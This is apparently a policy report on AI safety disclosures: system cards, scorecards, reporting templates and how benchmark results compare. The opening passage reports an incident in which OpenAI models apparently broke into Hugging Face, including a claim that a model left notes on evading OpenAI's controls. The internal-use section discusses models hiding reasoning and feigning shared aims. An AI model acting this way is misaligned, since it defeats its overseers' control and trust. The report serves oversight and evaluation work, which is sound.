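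Three campaigners also argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's top threshold, "Critical". OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of the three, Johnston, conceded that the wording left room for doubt. The threshold mentions unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether the models had reached the threshold, but it promised to publish a technical report after finishing a review.

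### What officials have used

The incident also led officials with legal powers to read the reports. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve 11 categories of documents, including everything about earlier break-ins by its models and about staff concerns over testing. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General, one of the 15, announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

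The attorneys general relied on OpenAI's own post about the incident, a technical timeline from Hugging Face and news reports. Their letter did not cite a system card or a safety framework. Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Some of the most worrying claims in the letter came from unnamed people who had spoken to Reuters, including the claim that a model had apparently left notes on how future versions of itself could get around OpenAI's controls.

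The officials had some innocent reasons for ignoring the routine documents. None of the 15 states is California, New York or Illinois, so they had no frontier AI law like those states' to enforce. They instead cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, under which an account of what happened matters more than a policy about what should happen. OpenAI's framework could still become evidence later, because the letter also covers any policy for keeping its tests safe. But the first officials to act in public didn't mention the framework, even though the campaigners had spent weeks on its wording.

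Much official reading would leave no public trace. The EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services receive documents that the public never sees. If an official read one and called the developer with a question, the report would have been decision-useful, but nobody outside would know. California's yearly public reports on safety incidents won't reveal this kind of use either. Neither the public record nor the legal requirement that developers send the reports shows whether regulators use them.

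### How scorecards turn disclosures into grades

Most people will never read a system card, but they may see a grade based partly on one. Two large scorecards cover the frontier developers, and they work very differently.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used system cards, frameworks, research papers, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey, to which five replied.

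Panel members then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. In risk assessment, for instance, they considered which dangerous abilities a company had tested for, how openly it had described its elicitation, and whether outsiders had tested the model before release. These factors had no fixed weights, so one expert could base a grade mostly on elicitation and another mostly on outside testing. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

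Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Three companies failed: xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Someone who saw only the letter grades would know that OpenAI had dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to the same grade as Google DeepMind, but not that its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+ and well above Google DeepMind's 2.01.

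The overall grade also covers much more than safety disclosures, including companies' military work, lobbying and record of handling harms, whether they answered the institute's survey, and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. These may be reasonable criteria, but the risk assessment grade is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how well a company tests its models. OpenAI ranks first on that grade, although it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+.

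The graders are not always separate from the campaigners. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven graders, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Future of Life Institute says it chose panel members who had no conflicts of interest. A more basic weakness, which it acknowledges, is that it cannot check most company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

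The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to judgment. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for each item it discloses in enough detail, whether or not the facts reflect well on it. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then respond to its draft score.

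The average score rose by 9.7 points, to just under 41, after companies replied, mostly because they clarified or added to what they had disclosed. Almost a quarter of the average company's score therefore depended on this exchange, and a company that didn't contest its initial score could look more secretive than its rivals for that reason alone.

IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14. The index covers all aspects of making and selling a model, including training data, energy use, labour and customers, and only five of its 100 indicators concern risks. Companies did poorly on those five. Only four of the 13 tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

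The researchers also tested, in effect, how easily readers could find the information. Seven companies had prepared reports for the index. For the other six, the team searched public documents and had an AI agent search separately for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the experts had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed material they had found for eight. Some of what the agent retrieved was irrelevant, and only an expert could recognize this. The experts spent weeks on the task, so a journalist or an official with only an afternoon will probably miss more.

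### Whether the two indexes agree

Eight developers appear in both indexes, so the two rankings can be compared. The transparency scores below come from Wan and colleagues, the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) | Rank | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Rank |
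|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | 2.01 (C) | 3 | 41 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 4 | 31 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 7 | 32 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 8 | 18 | 7 |

At first sight, the two indexes rank the eight developers similarly. They put the same developer ahead in 23 of the 28 possible pairs, and their rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

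But most of this agreement comes from the gap between the top three and everyone else. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2. An investor could use either index to tell Anthropic from Mistral, but would reach conflicting conclusions about DeepSeek and Meta depending on which index they used.

DeepSeek accounts for most of the difference. It earns points for transparency because it publishes its models' weights and shares a good deal about their design and the hardware used to train them. It has no published safety framework, so the Future of Life Institute's panel failed it in that domain. Both results are reasonable, because one assesses transparency and the other assesses safety frameworks.

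The scores on the five risk indicators alone are closer to the institute's order, with only DeepSeek out of place. Anthropic and OpenAI each met three of the five, Google, Meta and DeepSeek each met one, and Alibaba, xAI and Mistral met none. The comparison is still rough because the transparency scores are for models that were current in May 2025, while the institute's evidence runs a year later. Some of the disagreement may reflect what companies did in between.

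Even perfect agreement between the two indexes would not prove that the top-ranked developers are safer. Both rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a polished but misleading system card could raise a developer's rank in both.

### Whether grades change what developers do

The best evidence of an effect concerns disclosure itself. When the Transparency Index asked companies to submit their own reports for its 2024 edition, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues say much of it concerned the people who prepare training data, the computing power used in training, and usage policies. So in at least some cases, companies published information because they were going to be scored on it.

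Another example, closer to severe risks, is disclosure of how companies protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made safety pledges to the White House found that 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies had disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies are different, so we can't use these figures to measure the index's effect. Companies may also have disclosed their security measures without improving them.

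The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Stanford HAI reported as a decline in transparency. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the energy and computing power it used for training. But the researchers had also replaced or rewritten all but nine of the 100 indicators and made several of them stricter, so readers can't tell from the averages how much of the drop came from companies disclosing less.

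Evidence that grades change safety practices is weaker still. Meta rose from a D to a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's latest index after publishing a more detailed framework, but it was also facing new legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The institute reports that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Their practices might have been worse without the index, or the index might have made no difference. To find out, researchers would need something like the before-and-after studies of restaurant grades.

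Scores may have influenced lawmakers more than companies. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. This is the researchers' own account, and one of the project's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU Code of Practice. But the account is plausible, because legislators deciding whether to make disclosure compulsory need to know what companies leave out when it is voluntary, and a 100-item index is well suited to showing this.

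Companies have become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted for the Transparency Index agreed to prepare a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. xAI, which had answered the Future of Life Institute's earlier surveys, did not answer the latest one. The five big American developers in the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one.

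## What the proposed reporting templates ask for

A reporting template is a fixed list of items that a disclosure must or should contain. Developers can use it to learn what readers will look for before they publish a system card, whereas a grader can point out omissions only afterward. A template also makes gaps easier to notice, because a reader who expects to find the number of questions in a test will see when it is missing.

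Researchers and governments have proposed three kinds of reporting template. Some cover a developer's standing policy on severe risks, others cover one model and its tests, and a few cover a continuing activity, such as a company's use of its own unreleased models. Because the activity is continuing, this last kind must specify when to report as well as what to include. Kolt and colleagues' 2024 proposal, which came before most of these templates, sorted broad categories of information by recipient but wasn't a form that a developer could fill in.

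### STREAM and biological tests

The most detailed template for test results is STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers benchmark tests of abilities that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Benchmark tests score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions or tasks. The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two system cards, to see whether different graders would reach similar scores.

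STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A test normally doesn't have to meet all of them, because some apply only to human graders, some only to AI graders, and some only if the developer compared the model with people. A multiple-choice test has to meet 19 or 20, and a test with one kind of grader has to meet 22 or 23.

The standard includes invented examples of good reporting, which show that a score on its own can mislead. A fictional model averages 47.3% on a test, and human experts average 62%. If both figures are from the same test, the model's lower score looks reassuring. But when the testers give the model extra supporting software and more computing time, and count the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%, slightly above the experts.

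The first group of criteria, on threat relevance, lets a reader work out what a score could prove. The developer describes the kind of attacker and weapon it has in mind, gives a sample question, and explains which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. An easy test is better for ruling out an ability than for ruling it in. If a model can't answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, it probably can't guide a beginner through the real work. A high score on the same test is much weaker evidence of danger, because the real work is harder.

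Nine criteria cover how the developer built and graded the test, which helps readers judge whether the score is reliable. They include the number of questions, their format, and who wrote the answer key. McCaslin and colleagues point out that for its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published test from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but readers can't interpret the score without knowing exactly what changed. If people graded the answers, the developer should state their qualifications and how often they agreed with each other. If an AI model graded them, the developer should name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with a person's, since AI graders sometimes favour answers from their own model family.

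The elicitation criteria help a reader decide whether the score understates the model's abilities. The developer states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and what its testers did to draw out those abilities. The performance criteria cover the average or highest score (ideally both), the statistical uncertainty, and any results under other conditions. The highest score can matter more than the average because a single dangerous answer may be enough to help an attacker.

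The developer should also compare the model's score with a baseline, usually the performance of human experts. It should report how long the experts had, whether they could use the internet, and what reason they had to try hard. Rushed or bored experts would score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that didn't test people must explain why and offer another comparison. In some cases the developer may compare the new model with existing ones, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which models become steadily more dangerous while each one looks similar to the last.

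The final group covers the conclusion the developer drew from all its tests. Readers should learn how much each test counted, how the model's abilities might improve over the next three to six months, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The developer must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, which is the criterion most closely related to usefulness for decisions.

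### Partial credit and secret details

Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the developer supplies only the minimum.

| Item | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between human graders | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic |
| Elicitation | A list of the methods and tools | A detailed account, including limits on time or computing |
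| Statistical uncertainty | A measure such as a confidence interval | The number of test runs as well |
| Time to consider the results | Some statement about it | A rough figure |

A developer that leaves out part of the minimum gets no points for that criterion, even if it includes some of the extra detail. The information must also be in the system card itself, so if a benchmark's designers published scores for human experts in their own paper, the developer must repeat them. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a test unless its report fully satisfies every criterion, and they award half points mainly to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

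Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact methods that got past a model's safeguards. The developer can leave these out without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and confirms this in the system card. The independent party then signs an attestation, a statement about the material it has seen. For sample questions, the developer can black out the sensitive parts, as long as readers can still tell how hard the task is.

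The standard includes a three-page form, mostly fill-in-the-blank sentences, to save developers time. The developer fills in the first part once for all its chemical and biological tests, and the second part separately for each test. Many answers need only a few sentences.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer that never checked its AI grader against anything else can still get full marks for that criterion by briefly explaining why. It could also fully describe a badly designed test, draw the wrong conclusion from it, and still score well. Grading only the reporting is sensible, since a full description lets an expert find such flaws, but a high score doesn't mean that the model is safe or was tested well. The standard also calls for a description of other important evidence, but graders won't notice if a developer leaves out a test that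 nobody outside the company knows about.

The standard also doesn't fully cover human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. This is a serious gap because the most important evidence in STREAM's own example of how to explain a conclusion is an uplift study with beginners. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies. A study lasting a few days may miss what people could learn over months, and participants may have to make a harmless substitute for a pathogen, which could be easier or harder to make than the real thing. Developers should therefore explain how they chose the task and what it leaves out. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

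McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three system cards, partly to guide later versions. No later version or extension seems to have appeared yet.

### METR's example of a safety framework

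The closest thing to a template for standing policies is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, with blanks for a real developer to fill in, and lets anyone copy it.

METR first based the text mainly on the EU Code of Practice. In November 2025, after California passed SB 53, METR revised the text to cover that law too and added sections on internal-use risk reports and on recording changes to the framework. A key marks which passages come from EU rules, which from SB 53, and which from neither. A campaigner who finds a section missing from a company's framework can use the key to see whether the law is likely to require it.

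In the example, an imaginary developer runs light tests whenever the computing effort behind a model doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or gives more teams access. It does a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and then at least every six months for its most capable model, with some exceptions.

METR is more cautious about thresholds. The August 2025 version suggested one for cyberattacks, which a model would reach if it succeeded half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer would need strong protection against theft before building such a model, and would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities. But METR noted that the EU Code doesn't prescribe these thresholds and that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

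The November version has an even broader disclaimer. METR does not believe that the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that it is what METR would recommend if there were no legal requirements. METR also doesn't promise that the example fully complies with the law. So a company that copied the text could satisfy most of a regulator's checklist and still have a policy that METR considers inadequate.

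### Reports on models used in-house

Developers use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, by February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model to the public. California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of internal use but largely let the companies decide what to include. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers one guide to what such reports should contain, covering both states and the EU. The paper acknowledges that it is less clear how far EU law covers internal use.

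The guide covers harm from a model that misbehaves on its own and from an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. In each case, the developer asks whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes its test scores, the share of the company's own programming tasks it can do, and how well it can hide its reasoning. Testers look for evidence of motive by putting the model in situations where it seems to be unwatched and recording any bad behaviour. Opportunity depends on what the model is allowed to do, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the company's monitoring catches. For insiders, the developer would report how much the model adds to what people can already do with public models, how it vets staff, and how many people can use versions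 without the usual refusals.

Delaney and colleagues expect a claim that a model lacks the means to cause harm to get weaker as models improve. They think a claim that it lacks the opportunity holds up best if the company keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. They think safety will depend mostly on motive in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is the hardest of the three to measure, since models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

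The guide's most useful addition may be its reporting schedule. Under the guide, a developer should submit a full update within 14 days if a new model or an unexpected incident seriously undermines its previous argument that internal use is safe. It should also report every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one. If Anthropic had followed this schedule with Mythos Preview, and counted February 24 as the first day of use, a regulator would have received a report by March 10, four weeks before the public announcement. With quarterly reports alone, the regulator might not have learned about the model until after the announcement.

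Under the guide, a developer should also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it left out any item on the list. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act independently. The developer gives the regulator information about insiders in a confidential annex, because a description of its defences would help someone trying to get around them.

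Its standard of acceptable risk is more debatable. A developer has to argue that using a model in-house isn't meaningfully riskier than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public. That makes sense for judging how much danger one company adds. But public models keep getting more capable, so the same standard would permit more dangerous internal models every year, a ratcheting effect that McCaslin and colleagues warn about.

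### Forms and guidance from governments

The EU's Model Documentation Form belongs to the Code of Practice's transparency chapter, which applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. The provider records basic facts about a model, including its design and size, its licence, how it was trained and on what data, and how much computing power and energy training took. The form shows which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build products on the model. Authorities receive their items only if they ask. The results of dangerous-capability tests belong in the EU Model Report, not in this form.

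In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 governments' voluntary principles for advanced AI. Companies answer a seven-section questionnaire on topics including risk assessment, security and labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions are about a company's general practices, so the answers needn't mention what happened with any particular model.

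NIST is drafting a more formal template that could become an international standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) divides the information about a dataset or model into required, recommended and optional fields, and most are optional. The dataset template, for example, requires only the field that identifies the dataset, while evidence of the dataset's quality is optional. The draft's strictest rule is that any information in a document that matches a field must appear in that field, and nothing irrelevant may appear there. That would help readers find information, but a document could meet the standard and still contain very little.

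The NIST draft also defines a model as its design and learned parameters, which leaves out separate filters that block dangerous answers. Amironesei and Dunietz chose this definition because they couldn't find a principled way to include some surrounding parts and exclude others. But developers often rely on those filters to argue that a model is safe to release, so a system card that kept to this definition would omit much of that argument.

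Government testing bodies have also written guidance for evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group includes nine countries and the EU and was formerly the network of AI safety institutes. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers who adjust their prompts or scoring along the way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With that record, a reader could tell whether the testers were fixing a fault or adjusting the test until they got the score they wanted. The network's guidance builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, uplift studies or attempts to break a model's safeguards.

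*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's industry department (ISED), applies to all kinds of evaluation and lists five things every evaluator should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, even though developers run many of the tests it covers.

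ISED also explains why almost every score needs a margin of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a rival gets 87, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better. Like Kolt and colleagues, ISED would vary the detail by recipient. The public would get the least, trusted bodies such as governments would get more, and the developer that has to fix the problem would get the full findings.

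### Which decisions the templates could serve

| Template | What it covers | Main readers | Obligation | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | One model's chemical and biological benchmark tests | Outside experts and the public | Voluntary | 28 criteria in six groups |
| METR's example framework | A developer's standing policy | Regulators and the public | Voluntary, but based on legal duties | Eight parts, from risk assessment to updates |
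| Delaney and colleagues' guide | Continuing internal use of models | Regulators, with a public summary | Voluntary guide to reports that state laws require | Means, motive and opportunity, for models and for insiders |
| EU Model Documentation Form | One model's design, training and distribution | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Basic facts, sorted by recipient |
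| OECD framework | A company's general practices | The public | Voluntary | Questions in seven sections |
| Amironesei and Dunietz's draft | One dataset or model | The public | Voluntary | Mostly optional fields |
| ISED's guidance | Any evaluation | The public, trusted bodies, developers | Voluntary | Five minimum items |

STREAM would most help a regulator deciding whether to order more biological tests, because it shows whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it was poorly tested. The internal-use guide could help a state agency decide whether to question a developer while a model is still used only internally. A campaigner could use METR's example to decide whether a framework has a gap worth complaining about. The EU form is more useful to a business choosing a model to build on than to anyone worried about weapons. The OECD questionnaire seems less likely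 to affect a decision, though a legislator might use it to find out which practices are common enough to make compulsory.

None of these templates defines how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must stop. METR's example comes closest, but its thresholds are only suggestions. The templates also don't commit a regulator to a response if a developer's answers are bad.

STREAM also has no equivalent for the risks that have caused the most public argument. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was about hacking and long-range autonomy. If STREAM had covered those abilities, a system card that followed it would have explained what evidence could have changed OpenAI's mind and whether any of its own experts disagreed. The internal-use guide lists tests of hacking and independent work, but in much less detail, and the results would go mainly to regulators.

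## Comparability and its limits

A template can get two developers to report the same items without making their results comparable. Accountants warn that comparability is not the same as uniformity, and this applies to system cards too.

Two reports can use the same headings and still describe different measurements. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out about a month apart, and both have sections on biological threats, tests against the company's own thresholds, and outside testing. The headings help a reader find matching passages, but they don't show whether the companies asked the same questions or gave their models the same number of tries. Reports with different layouts can be comparable if each describes its tests fully.

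### What has to match

To compare two test results, a reader needs to know each test's model version, active safeguards, elicitation method, question format, scoring rule, number of runs and human baseline. If any of these differ, the developers have to at least state the differences, so that the reader can judge how much of the gap between the results comes from the models.

A developer can test the released model, an earlier snapshot of it, or a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The helpful-only version gives better evidence of what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals, while the released model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get. When OpenAI's o1 was new, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported only on "low-refusal" versions, a term it didn't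 clearly define, and Google reported only with safeguards on. A low score for Google's model could have reflected either less knowledge or more refusals.

Differences in elicitation can be just as large. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, quotes an extreme case from ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles. Astra scored 63% on one ARC Prize test, and 99% with new software connecting the model to the test. Yet many developers don't describe their elicitation. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports in late 2025, it found some description from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI listed several methods without specifying which tests it had used each one for.

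Developers also differ in how they count attempts, and the method can vary even within one card. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI gave its model 12 tries at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as passed if any try succeeded. For self-improvement tasks, OpenAI often allowed only one try, and for multiple-choice biology questions it used the model's most common answer across 32 tries.

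A reader can't convert a score from one scoring method to another using the averages alone. Suppose model A always solves a tenth of the hacking tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each try. With one try per task, both score about 10%. If one success in 12 tries is enough, A still scores 10%, but B scores 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If the tester takes the most common of 32 answers, B may score close to zero, because a wrong answer can appear more often than the right one.

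Human baselines matter because many thresholds depend on how well experts do. The experts need to take the same test as the model, in the same format, or the results may unfairly favor one side.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked how many of these details developers publish. They applied STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed cards available, so the results provide little evidence about less open companies.

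For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the card satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Only one person initially assessed the Gemini card. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

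The best parts of the three cards combined met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. The accounts of individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's account of its best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its account of another met eight of 22. Anthropic's account of its best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19.

The seven unmet criteria included some of the most useful for comparing results. None of the cards gave a sample question, fully described the elicitation for a test, or stated what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests consisted of 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

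Some gaps would have been easy to fill, because one developer had published what another left out. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks a model to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind gave labelled margins of error but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no labelled margins of error. Readers therefore could not compare all three results using both expert scores and margins of error.

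Google DeepMind compared its Gemini model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The researchers point out that the comparison is flawed on the VCT, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

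### A question format that hid a gain

OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 also compare differently on the harder version of the VCT. In the o3 card, OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, later recommended a format in which the model must identify every correct answer and no incorrect ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

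| Format | o1 | o3 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Pick every correct answer and no others | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

The harder format leaves less room for luck and partial knowledge. A model guessing at a question with four options and one right answer will be correct a quarter of the time. If it has to decide whether each of four statements is true, there are 16 possible combinations, and with ten statements there are 1,024. A model that recognises one true statement but misses another may pass in the easier format and fail in the harder one.

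Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. A reader would have had little reason to suspect this from a score of 59%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the nine-point gain, which is more than twice its standard error if SecureBio used all 322 questions in the current test.

OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But anyone using the card to decide whether o3 needed more testing than o1 would have seen no improvement in virology.

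OpenAI has since adopted the harder format, which also makes its headline figures misleading to compare over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in September 2026, so a reader who compared the headline figures on its card and o3's would conclude that OpenAI's models had got slightly worse at virology. In the harder format, o3 scored 44%, so the score had risen by about 12 percentage points.

### Refusals counted as successes

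OpenAI reports two scores for Astra on the VCT, 55.78% and 63.11%. The higher score counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI uses it as a cautious upper limit because refusals can hide what a model knows.

Testers can score a refusal in three obvious ways. Suppose a model could correctly answer a share *p* of the questions but refuses a share *r* of them at random. Its score is *p*(1 − *r*) if refusals count as failures, *p* if the tester leaves them out, and *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) if they count as successes. A model that could answer 60% of the questions and refuses a quarter would score 45%, 60% or 70%. If the next model could also answer 60% but refuses half, the scores become 30%, 60% and 80%, so it looks much weaker, unchanged or more dangerous depending on the rule.

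OpenAI publishes scores under both the strictest and the most generous scoring rules for its four tests of whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon. If every refusal scored zero in the unadjusted results, a reader can also calculate the score with refusals excluded.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
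| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds if refusals count as successes and two if they count as failures. Only the tacit-knowledge test passes or fails depending on this choice. It has just 60 questions, so the difference between 63.3% and 90% comes from 16 of them. The choice probably didn't affect the safeguards, since OpenAI was treating the model as "High" risk in biology as a precaution.

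Counting refusals as successes makes sense for ruling out a danger. Astra fell short of the ProtocolQA threshold even with every refusal counted as a success, so its refusals can't explain the low score. But the same rule distorts comparisons between models, because a model that refuses more looks more capable. OpenAI warns that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, and attributes most of the very large jumps in its scores to safety training. A commentary on the system card, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also concludes that these jumps are probably artefacts of the scoring.

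Leaving refusals out of a model's score can bias the result if the model refuses some kinds of question more than others. In a report on another model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on two of its tests once it corrected for refusals, but had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model answers only a tenth of a test, its corrected score isn't directly comparable with that of a model that answered the whole test.

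A developer could avoid much of the problem by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which has the refusals removed. OpenAI does this for its higher "Critical" threshold in biology, but not for the four tests above. Removing the refusals can change other abilities too, so the helpful-only version is an imperfect substitute for the released model. On one protein test, the released Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35.

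### The same test in two cards from September 2026

The scoring of the 2025 cards now describes old practice, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The September 2026 cards for OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 show what has changed. Both companies used the VCT.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals as successes | 58% |
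| Model version | One trained to refuse | Unclear: the final version or an earlier helpful-only one |
| Question format | Select every true statement and no others | "Multiple-choice", with details left to earlier cards |
| Number of runs | Not stated | An average of "all trials", number not stated |
| Margin of error | None in the text | 95% interval in a chart |
| Human comparison | About the 80th percentile of experts (31%) | The average expert (22.1%) |
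| Sample question | None | None |

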